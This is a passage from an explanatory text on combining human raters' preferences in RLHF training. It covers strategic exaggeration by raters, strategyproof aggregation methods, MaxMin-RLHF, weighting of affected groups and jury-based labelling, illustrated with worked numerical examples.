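Developers often have several answers from each rater already. The 227 people who labelled MultiPref gave about 184 judgments each, and Whitfill and Slocum's five raters gave about 5,000 each. In anonymous datasets, keeping a code for each rater would be enough to link that rater's answers. Having too few raters is harder to correct afterwards. Developers can learn a great deal about five people from thousands of their judgments, but they would learn much more about how preferences vary among the system's users from two judgments by each of several thousand people.

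## Exaggerating raters and people with more at stake

Grades, dollar amounts and repeated choices show the strength of a rater's preferences only if she answers honestly. A rater who will use the finished system, or who has strong views about what it should tell other people, may answer in whatever way gets her the result she wants. A rater with nothing to gain from the result is more likely to be honest, but she is seldom the person the system's answers affect most.

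### How one rater can move an average

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each compare answers x and y many times. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so the developers can work out the strength of each person's preference from how often he or she picks x. They average the three figures and train the system to give the better answer:

| Rater | How much better x is for this rater | Picks x if honest |
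|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1 | 27% |
| Ben | 0.8 | 69% |
| Carla | 0.8 | 69% |
| Average | 0.2 | 55% |

When raters choose honestly, x wins by an average of 0.2. But if Anna picks x only 12% of the time, the developers conclude that y is better for her by 2. The average then falls to −0.13, and y wins. Anna can exaggerate without stating a number, just by picking y more consistently than someone with her real preference would.

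Anna can also get her way under standard training, which pools the raters' choices instead of estimating each rater's preference. If she picks y every time, x wins only 46% of all comparisons. If Ben and Carla respond by picking x every time, x wins 67%, and the data then show only how many people prefer each answer. A rater's error rate indicates how strong her preference is, so she can fake a stronger one by making fewer errors. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that under standard training a rater always gains by exaggerating the strength of her preferences further, however much she already exaggerates.

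A rater can also lie about things that don't matter to her. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example like this one. Anna cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. Answer *a* scores 0.5 on each, while answer *b* scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, *a* is worth 1 in total and *b* is worth 0.75. If Anna claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, *a* appears to be worth 0 to her, so its total falls to 0.5 while *b*'s stays at 0.75. The developers then choose *b*, and Anna gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

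In the worst case, a single liar can destroy nearly all the welfare available. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, every rater but one would gain a lot from the first answer. The last rater would gain nothing from the first answer and almost nothing from the second. She gets the developers to choose the second answer by claiming to love a feature of it that nobody cares about.

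### What honest methods give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, a method under which honesty is optimal whatever the others do cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible welfare. The proof uses a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite: if there are at least three answers and raters may rank them in any order, a method of this kind that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two answers.

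Suppose the method always follows Anna, who is one of ten raters. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others. Her second choice is worth almost 1 to her and is the favourite of the other nine. The method picks the first answer, for a total of 1, although the second would give nearly 10. A method restricted to two fixed answers can do even worse, because both may be worthless.

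The limit does not apply if the possible systems and preferences have more structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the system can vary each feature without changing the others. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, then trains the system on the median weight for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it assumes the lowest welfare that is plausible given the data.

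Suppose three raters' weights on brevity are −5, 1 and 2. The median is 1, so the system gives short answers. The first rater dislikes them, but she gets the same result if she reports −500. The other two have no reason to exaggerate, since they are already getting what they want. If the developers knew every reported weight exactly, honesty would be optimal. In practice they estimate the weights from choices that contain errors, and an error can push a median to the wrong side of zero. The guarantee is therefore approximate:

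gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, d is the number of features, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. κ is large if a rater's comparisons give the developers little information about some of the answers the system might learn to give. Quadrupling n roughly halves the most a rater can gain by lying.

The example also shows that the method can lower welfare. The raters' weights on brevity add up to −2, so short answers do more harm than good. Because the system can adjust each feature freely, only the sign of the median matters. The method therefore amounts to a majority vote on every feature, which resists exaggeration because it ignores how strong the raters' preferences are.

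Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their system approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. For k raters who each make n comparisons, their bound on the welfare loss is the sum of a term of order √(d/k) and a term of order k√(d/n). Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second, so when the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

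The first part depends on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average in large groups. This is true if the weights are symmetric around their average, the same condition that the sign estimator needed. But if the weights are spread like the preferences in the medicines example, the median stays at 0.3 and the average at −0.06 however many raters the developers recruit, so the method would make the wrong choice every time.

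### Choosing a system by its effects on people

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside how developers estimate preferences and study how to combine them. They also assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, but in their model the system faces questions with two options each. They describe a system by its impact, which is one number for each feature:

impact = average over questions of (difference between the options × (chance of choosing the first − 1/2))

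A system's impact on a feature is how much more of that feature it delivers than a coin toss would. A person's welfare is the sum of these impacts, each multiplied by her weight on that feature. If a system delivers 0.3 more brevity than a coin toss and 0.2 less warmth, someone whose weights are 2 and 1 gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. Two systems with the same impact on every feature are equally good for everybody, so developers can choose among impacts instead of among settings of a model's parameters. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and total welfare is highest at a corner of that shape.

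In this setting, a method makes honesty optimal for each person, whatever the others do, exactly when it in effect offers her a menu of impacts and picks her favourite. The menu must depend only on the other people's reports, so she can't add to it by exaggerating. This condition describes every honest method but doesn't explain how to build one, and listing all such methods explicitly is a long-standing open problem.

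Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore look at smaller families of rules. The main one is voting by issues, where people vote on each question separately and an extra vote for an option never lowers its chance of winning. As in any vote between two options, nobody gains by voting against the one she prefers. This family includes random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and makes the choices she would make, so an option that 70% of people prefer has a 70% chance of winning. A single system can have the same effect without drawing names by varying its answers in the right proportions.

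Older theorems show that when people can have any preferences over the outcomes, random dictatorship is the only method that respects unanimity and gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. Preferences that are weighted sums of features are less varied, so other methods also qualify, including a majority vote on each question. But random dictatorship is close to what developers already do. If raters made no errors and each supplied the same share of the judgments on every question, standard training would produce a system that answers as a randomly drawn rater would.

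With two options per question, honest voting avoids Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, but it can still lose any share of the possible welfare. This happens when a few people care a great deal and most people lean slightly the other way. In the medicines example, random dictatorship gives answer x 70% of the time, although y is better on average. To see how much it loses in less extreme cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four collections of real choices:

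| Choices about | Average majority | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 83% | 15.7% |
| Which AI answer is better | 80% | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 70% | 41.8% |

Each loss is a share of the largest possible gain over choosing at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the loss limited because the extreme case does not arise in these data, but a third of the possible gain is a lot to give up for honest reports. Consistent choices also count as strong preferences in the estimates, so someone who picks carefully among kidney patients is counted as caring a lot, even if she will never need a kidney.

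### Raters with nothing to gain

A rater has a reason to exaggerate only if she cares what the system does. Someone paid by the hour to compare answers for a product she will never use gains nothing by faking strong preferences. Even a rater who cares has little influence in a large pool. If 1,000 raters each judge the same number of pairs, one who switches from always picking x to always picking y changes x's win rate by 0.1 percentage points. In a pool of five, like the one that put dollar amounts on answers, the same switch would change it by 20 points. Developers should therefore worry more about small panels of specialists, and about groups that agree in advance how to answer, than about the typical paid rater.

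Paid raters with no interest in the system may have little reason to read carefully, and they can only guess how much an answer matters to the people who need it. If developers recruit those people instead, the raters will know what is at stake, but they will also have a reason to exaggerate. In theory, payment rules can make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such rules are often impractical.

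### Giving more weight to the people affected

As Halpern and colleagues point out, developers have to generalise from the raters they sampled to a much larger population of users. Suppose one in ten people who ask about the two medicines actually takes them, and the system can give a short reassuring answer, a short warning or a full list of interactions:

| | Short answer | Short warning | Full list |
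|---|---|---|---|
| Value to patients | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Value to other users | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Average with a weight of 10% on patients | 8.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Average with a weight of 30% on patients | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Average for a jury of nine patients and three others | 3.75 | 6.0 | 7.25 |

The short answer wins if the developers count everyone equally, and it still wins if they decide that patients have more at stake and triple their weight to 30%. If they try to do as well as possible for whichever group is worse off, they choose the short warning. If they let a jury made up mostly of patients settle questions about medicines, the jury chooses the full list.

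All three approaches give each group some weight, but they differ in who sets it. The developers choose the 30% and apply it to every question. The jury gives patients 75%, but only on this kind of question. Helping the worse-off group also amounts to weighting the groups, and *MPO* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of training on a fixed weighted sum of their scores. Here the short warning has the highest weighted average whenever patients get between 43% and 57% of the weight.

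Developers can't apply weights to anonymous data, because they must know who gave each judgment. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers who know this can match any weighted average of the raters' preferences by changing how often each rater's judgments appear on each question. Developers who never think about weights still apply some, because the mix of raters they recruit determines whose preferences count.

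A milder option is to set a minimum welfare for each person and maximise the weighted average without letting anyone fall below it. With a weight of 30% on patients and a minimum of 4, the system would give the short answer half the time and the short warning the other half. The minimum works like extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the 2025 Community Alignment dataset, which contains over 200,000 judgments of AI answers by more than 3,000 people in five countries. They used data from the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 comparisons. Without a minimum, even the system with the highest total welfare left some of them worse off than if it had chosen at random. Minimums protected these people but lowered average welfare, mainly because of a few people whose preferences were far from everyone else's.

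### Helping the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a system for whichever group it currently serves worst. They need to know which choices came from the same person, but they don't need to know the groups in advance. They start with one reward model per group, assign each rater to the model that best predicts her choices, refit the models, and repeat until the groups stop changing. At each training step, they find which group's reward model scores the system lowest and adjust the system to raise that score.

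In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while Chakraborty and colleagues' method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played two groups of raters with different tastes and then judged how often each trained system's answers beat the original model's:

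| Training | Wins for group A | Wins for group B |
|---|---|---|
| For the worst-off group | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Standard, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Standard, A twice as large | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Standard, A ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Once group B was in the minority, standard training served it worse than the original model did. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, since Chakraborty and colleagues also fitted their group models to groups of equal size. In that comparison, group B gains 8 percentage points, which is uncertain with only 50 test prompts. Neither group had to lose much for the other to gain, so the tests don't cover the hardest disagreements.

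A more basic problem is that a group's choices don't show how well off it is. Adding 10 to all the patients' values in the medicines example would leave their choices the same. But the other users would then be the worse-off group whichever answer the system gave, and the method would pick the short answer. A weighted average depends only on gains and losses, so it would favour the same answer as before. To find the worst-off group, developers need a common zero point, such as the original system's answers, and have to assume that a score of zero means the same for everyone.

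The method also rewards people for appearing worse off than they are. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one rater values answer a at 0.5 and answer b at 0.75, while the other values a at 0.5 and b at 0.375. If both report honestly, the method chooses a, which gives each rater 0.5. If the first rater pretends that a is worth nothing to her, the method switches to b to protect her, so she gets 0.75 and the other rater gets only 0.375. Even with honest reports, the method identifies groups by their tastes rather than their stakes, so it may give priority to people with a minor complaint.

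### Choosing whose judgments count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for detecting toxic comments online that lets the person deploying it decide who should settle each question. A model first learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. That person then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit this description and averages their predicted judgments, then takes the median of these averages. The jury can change with the subject. For example, members of religious groups can fill more seats when a comment is about religion.

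Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this task. Compared with the original dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of raters matters, but we would need to know how much harm each comment did, and to whom, to tell whether the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues suggest including more women and Black people because they are common targets of harassment. This is a reasonable guess about who has the most at stake, but stakes also differ within these groups. The moderators also chose the juries' makeup without having to ask the people concerned.

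In a project called WeBuildAI, the US food charity 412 Food Rescue had donors, volunteers, recipients and staff help design an algorithm for deciding where donated food should go. According to Gordon and colleagues, participants built models of their own beliefs, which the algorithm treated as votes on each decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 19 participants, each of whom had compared 45 pairs of possible recipients on seven features, including poverty, distance and earlier donations.

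The participants mostly agreed on the direction in which each feature should count, but not on how much. As a result, they split on many decisions, by about 76% to 24% on average, so the outcome could depend heavily on whose votes got more weight. The reanalysis cannot show whose votes should have. Because it treats consistency as strength of preference, a recipient who found the comparisons confusing would count for less than a staff member who made such decisions every day, even though the recipient was the one who needed the food.
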